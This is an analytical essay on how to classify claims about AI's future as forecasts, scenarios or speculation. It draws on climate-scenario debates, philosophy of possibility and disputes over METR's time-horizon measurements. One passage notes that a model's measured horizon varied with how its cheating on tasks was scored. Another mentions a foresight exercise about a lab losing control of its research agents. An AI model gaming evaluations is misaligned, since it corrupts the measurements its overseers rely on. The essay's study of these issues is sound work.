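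Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate some probabilities from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on choices that societies haven't made yet. These choices also influence one another, so nobody can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. They feared that experts' subjective probabilities would look scientific and hide the uncertainty.

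Schneider was right about what users do with scenarios. If a reader treats every AI scenario in a set as equally likely, the OECD's set gives a 25% chance that progress stalls and a 25% chance that it accelerates, while the UK's set gives 0% and 20%. These differences result only from how each set divides up the possibilities, and Hobbs and colleagues say that their four scenarios don't cover every possibility.

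Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest against probabilities for detailed stories. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones happen, has about an 11% chance of happening in full (0.8¹⁰). Human choice also matters for the UK scenarios, which leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for one of these scenarios would apply to a world without such action.

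It makes more sense to give probabilities to ranges of a measurable outcome than to the stories themselves. A forecaster could say how likely the 50% time horizon is to be under 40 hours, between 40 and 400, or above 400 at the end of 2029. The ranges cover every possibility and don't overlap, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Human choices affect the outcome, but that is true of every economic forecast. These probabilities are forecasts separate from the stories, which remain scenarios.

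A user who has no trustworthy probabilities can instead work out how likely a scenario would have to be to justify a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would save £200 million, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. An official who cannot say whether the chance is 10% or 40% may still be confident that it is above 5%. She would need better estimates to decide on a safeguard that is worth buying only if the chance is above 25%.

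### A scenario that people read as a forecast

RCP8.5 is a set of assumptions about greenhouse gases that climate modellers published in 2011. It is the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" and is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. The modellers assumed a large population, slow growth in incomes, slow technical improvement, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range even among scenarios without climate policy.

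Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5, a deliberately high emissions scenario, "business as usual". That phrase suggests the future we will get if nothing changes, so it presented the scenario as a forecast. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). RCP8.5 would need coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which they considered increasingly implausible. They estimated that existing policies would lead to roughly 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5.

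Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's, and argued that it was the best match of the four pathways up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match was misleading, partly because emissions from land use made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels. A close match up to 2020 is weak evidence that emissions will follow the pathway for the rest of the century, because the four pathways differ little in their early years.

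Other defenders use RCP8.5 to study severe outcomes and don't rely on the match. Such outcomes could also follow from lower emissions if warming makes soils and forests release more carbon than expected. An engineer testing whether a sea wall would survive them has good reason to use RCP8.5, as long as she doesn't present the result as the expected one. This defence is sound, but it doesn't justify calling RCP8.5 "business as usual".

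Progress Continues is the AI scenario most open to the same misreading, because its name sounds like a default, its curve simply extends a measured trend, and some of the interviewed experts expected something like it. If a newspaper reports that the OECD expects AI to do month-long tasks by 2030, the newspaper has made an incomplete forecast and attributed it to a report that offered a scenario.

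## Telling speculation from supported scenarios

Supported and speculative scenarios differ in how much evidence there is for each step. Both describe something that could happen without claiming that it will, so the wording alone may not distinguish them.

### Three kinds of possibility

Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studies fields such as climate science, where researchers often can't give reliable probabilities. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, describes a dilemma about what they should call possible. If they count a future only once someone has shown it to be possible, they leave out dangers that nobody has studied yet. If they count every future that nobody has refuted, they have to take almost any story seriously. His solution is to report different kinds of possibility separately:

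| Class | What researchers have shown | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The statement is consistent with current knowledge | Next year's best model completes somewhat longer software tasks than this year's |
| Not falsified | Neither that it fits current knowledge nor that it conflicts with it | A model invents a way of learning that removes every limit on task length |
| Falsified | The statement conflicts with current knowledge | A model works out, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop |

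(Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do the last of these.)

*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) calls a possibility "verified" when it has been shown to be consistent with current knowledge. The word is misleading, because a verified possibility may never happen. Falsifying a possibility is a much stronger result, since it shows that the statement describing it is false if current knowledge is right.

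*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) shows what goes wrong when people merge the first two classes or the last two. In 2001 the IPCC based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models that left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had refuted a faster rise, but readers could easily have taken its absence from the range to mean that it was impossible. The IPCC has since added upper bounds to its model projections. AI scenarios based only on benchmark trends could mislead readers in the same way.

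Consistency is still a low standard. One of Betz's examples is the possibility that our galaxy has an even number of sun-like stars, which fits everything astronomers know, but nobody has any evidence for it. A step in a claim about AI therefore also needs a chain that connects it to present evidence, as Kuusi and colleagues ask. A step without such a chain is speculative, even if it contradicts nothing.

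Some philosophers think this focus on possibility goes too far. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* argues that climate models provide evidence about probabilities in at least some cases. AI trends can also provide such evidence. If a trend's record is long enough to support a range for next year, a forecaster who says only that the result is "possible" leaves out useful information.

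### Questions for each step

The classes are easier to apply to one step at a time than to a whole story. For each step, a reader can ask:

1. Does current knowledge rule it out? If it does, the claim is false, not speculative.
2. Has anyone shown that it fits both current knowledge and the other steps?
3. What present evidence leads to it: a measurement, a working prototype, a mechanism that someone has tested?
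4. Is that evidence about this step, or about an easier one nearby?
5. Would the conclusion fail without it?

The second question identifies claims that rest on a model's output. Betz points out that a simulation shows its result to be possible only if all its assumptions, taken together, are consistent with current knowledge. In an extreme case, the arithmetic of the OECD's accelerating curve gives an infinite task length in under six years, which nobody should call possible.

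The fourth question matters most for claims that AI will speed up its own development. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies in which coding assistants made programmers more productive, and a randomised trial in which the assistants gave expert programmers no benefit in their own area of expertise. Even consistent gains in coding speed wouldn't by themselves show that AI research as a whole gets faster, because researchers may still have to wait for the computing power and energy to run their experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find.

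Supporting a goal also requires showing that someone can bring the step about. In 2011 the WWF published a scenario in which the world runs entirely on renewable energy by 2050, and presented it as achievable. Betz objects that the scenario showed at most that the outcome was possible under many favourable assumptions, which policymakers may be unable to make true. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes a possible route to an automated researcher hasn't shown that it can follow that route.

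### When "if" becomes "then"

A condition can also disappear in the course of an argument. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) found this pattern in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Writers would begin with a remote possibility and end by treating it as a problem that needed immediate attention.

His clearest example is about ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That conditional is reasonable. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can defeat ageing within a relevant period is already complicit in murder, even though the treatment is no more likely than before.

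Nordmann argues that part of the trouble is that people confuse physical possibility, meaning anything the laws of nature allow, with technical possibility, meaning what people can build. He also criticises charts that extend Moore's law to all of technology as if it were a law of history. Readers of such charts can forget that the conclusion depends on the trend continuing.

He contrasts these arguments with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. People who hear that usually question the "if" by asking whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them.

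A paper on AI might open with "if models take over AI research, progress could become extremely fast", and a few pages later discuss how governments should act "during the period of extremely fast progress" without repeating the condition. A reader can keep track of the condition by copying it into the claim record's entry for every later claim that depends on it. Some of those claims will then look much weaker.

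Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people shouldn't waste it on implausible futures when present developments need attention. Defenders of speculative ethics reply that if ethicists could discuss only likely developments, research would go ahead without ethical guidance. They add that an unlikely outcome can still be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies. They think the important question is which topics are most valuable to work on, and that asking whether a topic is speculative distracts from it.

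This reply refutes the rule that people should ignore unlikely futures. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the lost "if", because an official who prepares for a 1% risk still needs to know that the risk is 1% and not 60%. The reply is also weaker for claims with an unsupported step, since nobody has a trustworthy probability for those. If severity alone justified attention, a writer could always get more of it by imagining a worse disaster.

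Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, offers a different way to use such accounts. Discussing the charge that nanoethics had become too concerned with futuristic ideas, such as devices that read thoughts, and neglected gradual changes that mattered more, he distinguishes three ways futures studies can guide decisions. If a prediction is reliable, decision-makers can prepare for what it describes. If they have a range of scenarios, they can look for measures that would work in all of them. When accounts of the future differ too much for either approach, decision-makers can still use them as evidence of what their writers currently believe, hope and fear.

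For example, an essayist who expects models to invent a new way of learning probably thinks that existing methods will stop producing progress. That belief is worth knowing, especially if he works at a laboratory that publicly says the opposite, but it isn't evidence that the invention will happen.

### The probability of a chain

Suppose a claim has five steps, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance if all the earlier ones happen. The figures here are only illustrative:

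| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models reliably complete week-long research programming tasks | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| A developer hands most of its research programming to them | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Research becomes several times faster, despite limited computing power for experiments | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| This produces models that choose research problems as well as leading scientists do | 0.7 | 0.24 |
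| Those models design systems that surpass the best people in most fields | 0.7 | 0.17 |

If a scenario requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a one-in-six chance. This result is very sensitive to the probability of each step. At 90% per step the chain would have a 59% chance, and at 50% only 3%. Long narratives, such as the later chapters of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, can have many more than five steps.

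If one step has no evidence, its 70% is made up, and so is the 17% for the whole chain. The supported steps still provide an upper limit. If there is evidence for the first three figures but none for the fourth, the chain's probability is at most 34%, because the whole chain can't be more likely than its first three steps. The reader can report that limit without inventing a number for the fourth step.

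The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. He won the nomination the following year. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was bound to give a low figure. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that help him in the fifth, so his chances there should be higher than 50%. Similarly, if AI models turn out to speed up research several times over, they are probably better at choosing research problems than forecasters had assumed.

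#### Other routes to the same outcome

The 17% is the probability of one story. The probability of its outcome, systems that surpass the best people in most fields, is higher if there are other ways to get there. Human researchers might find better methods without much help from AI. If there is a 20% chance that some other route succeeds when this chain breaks, the total is

0.17 + (0.83 × 0.20) ≈ 0.33.

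Multiplying the probabilities of the scenario's steps gives a 17% chance that superhuman AI arrives by that particular route. Other routes roughly double the probability that it arrives at all, so a critic who gives 17% as the overall probability understates it.

Betz describes a related mistake in studies of energy policy. Researchers noticed that every scenario they examined that met a climate target included drastic cuts in energy demand, and concluded that the cuts were necessary. But they hadn't examined every possible scenario, and the target might be achievable without the cuts. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that superhuman AI requires automated research because every published scenario that reaches superhuman AI includes it.

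Refuting all the known routes doesn't rule out the outcome either, since there may be a route nobody has thought of. Betz's example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create stable black holes that eventually swallowed the Earth. The collider's safety group argued that no consistent theory allowed for such black holes. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but objects that physicists might not have formulated the right theory yet.

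The safety group also had a better argument, which doesn't depend on a complete list of theories. Cosmic rays have been causing equally violent collisions for billions of years, and dense stars that would have trapped any resulting black holes still exist. Sceptics about AI seldom have such a general argument. Even a proof that language models can't reach human level would not rule out other designs, including the one LeCun proposes.

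### The OECD's superintelligence variant

Hobbs and colleagues call the two variants of their Progress Accelerates scenario, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, "speculative". They also conclude that the evidence suggests all their scenarios and variants are plausible.

The scenarios use nine indicators of AI capability, from language to robotics, each scored on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI rises from 2 or 3 on each indicator in 2025 to 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two physical ones by 2030. In the superintelligence variant, it scores above 5 on those seven and 5 on the physical ones. The scale ends at 5, so it doesn't specify what anyone would have to observe to give a higher score.

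The variant depends on several steps:

| Step | Evidence for it | What is missing or counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches people on most or all cognitive abilities by 2030 | Rapid progress on many tests; AI contributions to the algorithms used to develop AI | Poor continual learning; possible shortages of energy and computing power |
| Algorithms need far less data and computation | Past gains in efficiency | Data-efficient reasoning is still weak and may need new ideas |
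| AI surpasses the best people in most or all fields | Superhuman performance in single fields, such as chess | Evidence that this extends across fields |
| AI does kinds of intellectual work that people can't do at all | An argument that AI could use much more computation, data and memory than a brain | Any test or measurement |

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could exceed human abilities, and the last step is essential to only one of them. First, AI could do the same intellectual work as people, but faster, on a larger scale or more accurately. Each step of this version has at least weak evidence, so it is a weakly supported scenario. Second, AI could do kinds of work that people can't. The argument about computation and memory suggests that nothing obvious prevents this, but it doesn't show that more computation would produce new kinds of ability. This version therefore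 has the form of a scenario but only enough evidence to count as speculation. The OECD's label fits it, but is a little too harsh for the first version.

A future can be both speculative and plausible if "plausible" means that nobody has ruled it out. Hobbs and colleagues seem to use the word this way. They say that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of their scenarios, and treat this as support for the plausibility of them all. In Betz's terms, the second version of superintelligence is a possibility that nobody has falsified. Voros uses "plausible" to mean that a future fits current knowledge of how things work. Under that definition, it is less clear whether a speculative future like this one can be plausible, because nobody knows how AI would come to do intellectual work that people can't.

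Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted found superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades. Their opinions don't supply the missing step, because no one has experience of superintelligence. Betz warns against deriving probabilities from expert judgement when nobody has shown that the experts have relevant experience.

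The larger problem is that "plausible" is used for scenarios with very different amounts of support. Superintelligence requires everything in Progress Accelerates and more, so it can't be the more likely of the two. It would be more accurate to say that nobody has ruled out superintelligence by 2030, but one version of it depends on a step for which there is no evidence.

### What speculation is good for

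Planners often need to think about events they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues point out that a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 requires comprehensive planning even if its probability seems low. They recommend treating AI the same way, and choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding to prepare for. Without the plausibility condition, planners would have an endless list of disasters to plan for.

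According to GESDA's *Scenarios and foresight*, foresight exercises often combine real data with fictional prompts and props to disrupt participants' usual ways of thinking. One reason is that foresight groups tend to settle on positive or preferred futures. A story about a laboratory that loses control of its research agents could lead officials to discover that they don't know whom to call. That would be useful to learn even if the story was unlikely, because the gap in their plans already exists.

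Computer models can help in a similar way. Betz suggests that in some disciplines simulations may contribute more to thinking up possibilities than to testing them. The OECD's 10% acceleration, for example, was not measured, but it leads readers to ask what would happen if doubling times kept shrinking.

Speculation can also help researchers decide what to measure next. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects autonomously or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Until such evidence arrives, a speculative claim can justify preparations that are cheap or useful even if the claim is false, but it is a poor basis for an expensive commitment that makes sense only if the claim is true.

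### Moving a claim out of the class

A claim stops being speculative when someone finds evidence for every step that lacked it. Until then, more evidence for the other steps leaves it speculative. For example, another doubling of METR's time horizon would strengthen the case for the first step towards superintelligence but not for the last. A better test would be whether an AI system could repeatedly solve the kind of problems that expert teams had failed to solve with ample time and computing power, and do so in ways outsiders could check. Success in one field would still support only a claim about that field.

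An author can also remove the unsupported step by making a smaller claim. If someone instead refutes the step, the claim is false.

One claim that Nordmann listed as speculative in 2007 now has partial support. The claim, which he attributed to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others, is that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, criminal codes will have to hold machines responsible. If "agency" means working without help, the rise in METR's time horizons supports the first half of the claim, at least for software. The measurements don't support the second half, because lawmakers could hold the developer or the user responsible instead, however long the machine works alone.

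In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity before the end of the twentieth century. He expected it to then design even better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Nobody built such a machine by the end of the century, so his prediction about the date was wrong, although one miss is weak evidence against a probability only somewhat above 50%.

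Good's date was wrong, but his mechanism remains untested because nobody has built the machine that was supposed to design a better one. AI systems already help developers improve the algorithms used to build AI, which is evidence for a modest version of the mechanism's first step. There is still no evidence that such improvements would compound strongly enough to cause an explosion.

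## Classifying a claim when the underlying trend is disputed

A claim can be hard to classify even when there is evidence for every step, because qualified people disagree about what follows from that evidence. METR's time horizons are the leading example. In January 2026, METR published doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days for the same series. The projected time horizon for the end of 2028 is 130 times longer with the shortest doubling time than with the longest.

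Before choosing a label, a reader needs to know what people disagree about:

| Point of dispute | Question | Usual effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the measurements right? | The range gets wider, but the label seldom changes |
| Period | Where should the fitted line start? | A forecast for months ahead, one projection per period for years ahead |
| Shape | Is growth exponential, faster, or about to level off? | The same, with one projection per curve |
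| Drivers | Will the causes of the trend continue? | A scenario if the author explains the causes, speculation if an essential one has no evidence |
| Measure | Does the quantity stand for the capability in the claim? | The forecast of the quantity survives, but the claim about the capability needs its own evidence |

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the series. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking a shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the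 researchers estimated.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and for the models in the study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

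Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They extended the line to 167 hours, a working month, and got an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (their introduction gives mid-2031 as the end). That interval covers noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but not future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say cause most of their uncertainty. The result is therefore a projection, and the interval doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that AI will become able to do month-long tasks between those dates.

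### Errors in the data

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026) the same month about the earlier estimate, said he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

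In March METR corrected a mistake, which Alexander Barry explained in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The fitting code included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry also tried other defensible changes on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model measured at the time:

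| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Adjust for noise and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counterintuitively, better results on easy tasks can lower a model's horizon. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The noise adjustments are much less certain than the others, and Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers.

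Errors like these mostly affect the level of the series, which shifts a predicted date by a fixed amount. If a horizon should be 40% lower, the error is about three-quarters of a doubling, or two to five months at METR's three rates. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years if each takes seven months. A forecaster can allow for such errors by giving a wider range of dates.

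GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. In June 2026 METR gave its horizon as 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating by the model was scored, and didn't consider the figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. A forecast that "a model will pass 40 hours" could be right under one scoring rule and wrong under another, so the resolution criterion has to specify the rule. It should also say what happens if nobody measures the model, since METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases.

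Critics have found other weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps unintentionally. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 for the hard one. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* was that the conclusion also rests on six years of earlier measurements and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defence of long-run exponential growth, but it doesn't help establish whether one model is 20% better than another.

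### The period fitted

METR gets 196 days by fitting the line from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, and uses METR's unrounded rates:

| Start of fit | Doubling time | Growth after 90 days | Horizon after 90 days | Horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 2.0 times | 10.8 hours | 37,700 hours |
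| 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.6 times | 8.6 hours | 2,160 hours |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.4 times | 7.3 hours | 290 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the first figure in the last column is nearly 19 years of work, and the last figure is about seven weeks.

After 90 days, the projections from the three rates differ little compared with the uncertainty about the starting point. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the lower end, and the projections from the fastest and slowest rates don't differ by that much until about 11 months have passed. Until then, one forecast with a wide range can cover all three rates. After that, the choice of period matters more than any error in measuring Opus 4.5. The series can therefore support a forecast for some months ahead, but only a set of projections for the end of 2028. Eleven months is a rule of thumb for this series at that date,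 since a more precise measurement of the starting point would make the cut-off earlier.

The range for those first months does have to be wide. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the measurements are so noisy that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. In November 2025 a forecaster might have given an 80% chance that METR's highest estimate for a model released by late February would be between 5 and 20 hours. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, fall inside that range, and so do Barry's lower figures. (Such a range is easy to choose afterwards, so this is only an illustration of what the forecast would look like.)

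Results since then fit the faster rates better. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours, while even the 89-day line gives only about 14 hours for the end of that month. This is weak evidence about the exact pace, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A METR staff member had used the slower rate, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, they wrote that the forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

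The 89-day doubling time is itself uncertain. On the older set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 and a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. Extending that trend gives a horizon of about 6,500 hours at the end of 2028, less than a fifth of the 37,700 hours projected from the new set. Most of the difference came from revising the tasks, since the models were much the same. The March correction also lowers the projection, because it reduced the estimated horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. If it took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off the models of early 2024, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 92, and the projection from the new set would fall to roughly 21,000 hours.

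There is also no way to check these numbers with METR's current tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, fits METR's series from both 2019 and 2023 and calculates when each line reaches a working day, week, month and year. It correctly calls these dates an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues", not a forecast that AI will replace software products. The 5th to 95th percentile bands on its chart show only how the result varies with the choice of AI models, so they don't turn the projection into a forecast.

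### The shape of the curve

People who agree on the data and the period can still fit different curves. With H for the time horizon and t for time, three common ones are:

- exponential: log₂ H = a + bt
- accelerating: log₂ H = a + bt + ct², with c above zero
- logistic: H = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The accelerating curve bends upwards on a logarithmic chart. The logistic curve starts out as an exponential, reaches half its ceiling, L, at time m, and then levels off at L.

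A logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential before it bends. If H is the horizon and L is its ceiling, the logistic curve's height is 1 − H/L times that of the exponential it began as. The curve is therefore only 10% below the exponential when the horizon is a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below when the horizon is half its ceiling. The error bars on METR's estimates are usually about a factor of two in each direction, so the measurements might not reveal a ceiling until the horizon had reached half of it.

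Jonas Moss tested several shapes on METR's data, with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) as the latest model. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), he reports that four curves fitted about equally well but reached later milestones at very different times. His average dates for 50% success, with 95% intervals, were:

| Curve | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
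| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law can bend either way, and it bent upwards when Moss fitted it. The three curves that keep rising give dates that differ by ten months for month-long tasks and by two and a half years for 125-year tasks. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date. The estimated date stayed where his starting assumptions had put it, so the measurements contained almost no information about it, and an author who gets such a date from METR's series has mostly assumed it.

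METR replied in the comments that its data go back to 2019, and that curves other than the exponential looked like a poor fit to the early years, except perhaps a power law with slight acceleration. Moss refitted all the curves to the longer series and again found little difference in fit, although none of them fit a visible kink in the trend well. The longer record gives some reason to doubt strong acceleration, but it can't rule out a ceiling that progress hasn't reached yet.

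Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. For one recent model, he estimated about 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42. He later withdrew part of his account of METR's method, and a statistician who works with METR said his own, similar statistical model gave values twice as high as METR's. The disagreement about what models can do today is large, but it has less effect on when they would reach the milestones. Moss calculated that the shorter horizons delay those dates by about one to two years.

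Logistic curves also appear in arguments that AI progress will soon slow. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) added several logistic curves together, one for each wave of AI research. They found that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and would decline around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. But they fitted the curves to counts of well-known AI systems and of research papers, and the number of new systems can level off while each one becomes more capable.

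Their result is a projection about those counts. They also conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future, but that conclusion requires a further step from counts to capability. They prefer the logistic curve partly because it fits the number of papers on language models better than an exponential does. This is weak evidence, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is nearly an exponential, so the best logistic fit can hardly be worse than the best exponential fit.

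### The drivers

A fitted curve doesn't explain why horizons grew. According to Kwa and colleagues, training models to act as agents and, later, automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it down. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. The reasoning is presumably that developers can multiply a small budget quickly but a large one only slowly.

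Settling a dispute of this kind takes evidence about what drives the trend, which refitting the curve can't provide. Testing the prediction about reinforcement learning requires figures on what laboratories spend on it and what they get in return, most of which are private. A claim that automated research will shorten the doubling time needs evidence that AI speeds up research as a whole. If there is no evidence for a cause the claim depends on, the claim is speculative, even if its curve fits every past measurement. If there is some evidence for each cause, and the author explains how the causes interact and presents the result as one of several possible futures, the claim is a supported exploratory scenario.

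### Whether the measure stands for the capability

Even if everyone agreed that METR's time horizon would reach 40 hours next year, it wouldn't follow that AI could do an office worker's job for a week. Kwa, writing for METR, notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes. The best systems at the time solved only a little over 40% of them, although their horizons on METR's tasks were far longer than two minutes.

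The figure also depends on whom the researchers timed. When Kwa and colleagues studied a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI models' success was consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours could therefore take an experienced member of the team between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

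In Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin criticises the small and unrepresentative group of people METR timed, and argues that METR should have given most prominence to its results on more realistic tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", based on features of real work such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate. Witkin's criticism is therefore strongest against claims about what AI can do in an ordinary job now. Some evidence supports projections of how fast AI improves, but it only covers models released up to early 2025.

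Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmark scores rank models but don't show how much better one is than another, so nobody can use them to tell whether AI is accelerating. Time horizons avoid part of this problem because hours are real units. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) defends them on similar grounds, and adds that such a clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real.

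But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a good example of what worries Lewis. They estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't challenge the exponential growth of the horizons themselves, but they warn that difficulty may also level off or rise steeply in places among tasks longer than those in the current set.

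A forecast about METR's figure keeps its label despite the dispute. But "the horizon will double" and "AI will become twice as capable" need separate claim records, and the second is speculative unless someone defines "twice as capable" and gives evidence linking it to the horizon.

### Deep uncertainty and its levels

More measurements will settle some of these disputes. Others may be cases of deep uncertainty, a term Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined in 2003. Under their definition, as summarised in *Improving the link between the futures field and policymaking* (Van Dorsser, Walker and colleagues, 2018), uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how probable different values of its key parameters are, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement about how to value outcomes can change what a government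 should do about AI, but it doesn't affect whether a claim is a forecast.

Warren Walker divides uncertainty into four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. Van Dorsser and colleagues match each level to a way of making policy. The last column below is an addition for claims about AI:

| Level | What analysts can provide | Way of making policy | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
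| 1 | One estimate and how sensitive it is | Design the best policy for the predicted future | A forecast with a narrow range |
| 2 | Alternatives with probabilities | Weigh the cost of reducing each risk | A forecast with a wide range or several probabilities |
| 3 | Several plausible alternatives without probabilities | Look for a policy that works in most of them | One projection per model, or exploratory scenarios |
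| 4 | Only the knowledge that they don't know | Adapt the policy as events unfold | No forecast |

Van Dorsser and colleagues want analysts to choose their methods by level too, using Voros's classes of futures to connect the two. They build on an earlier suggestion to use forecasting where it is sensible to assume continuity and foresight elsewhere. They call their typology provisional because people in the field use its terms so differently.

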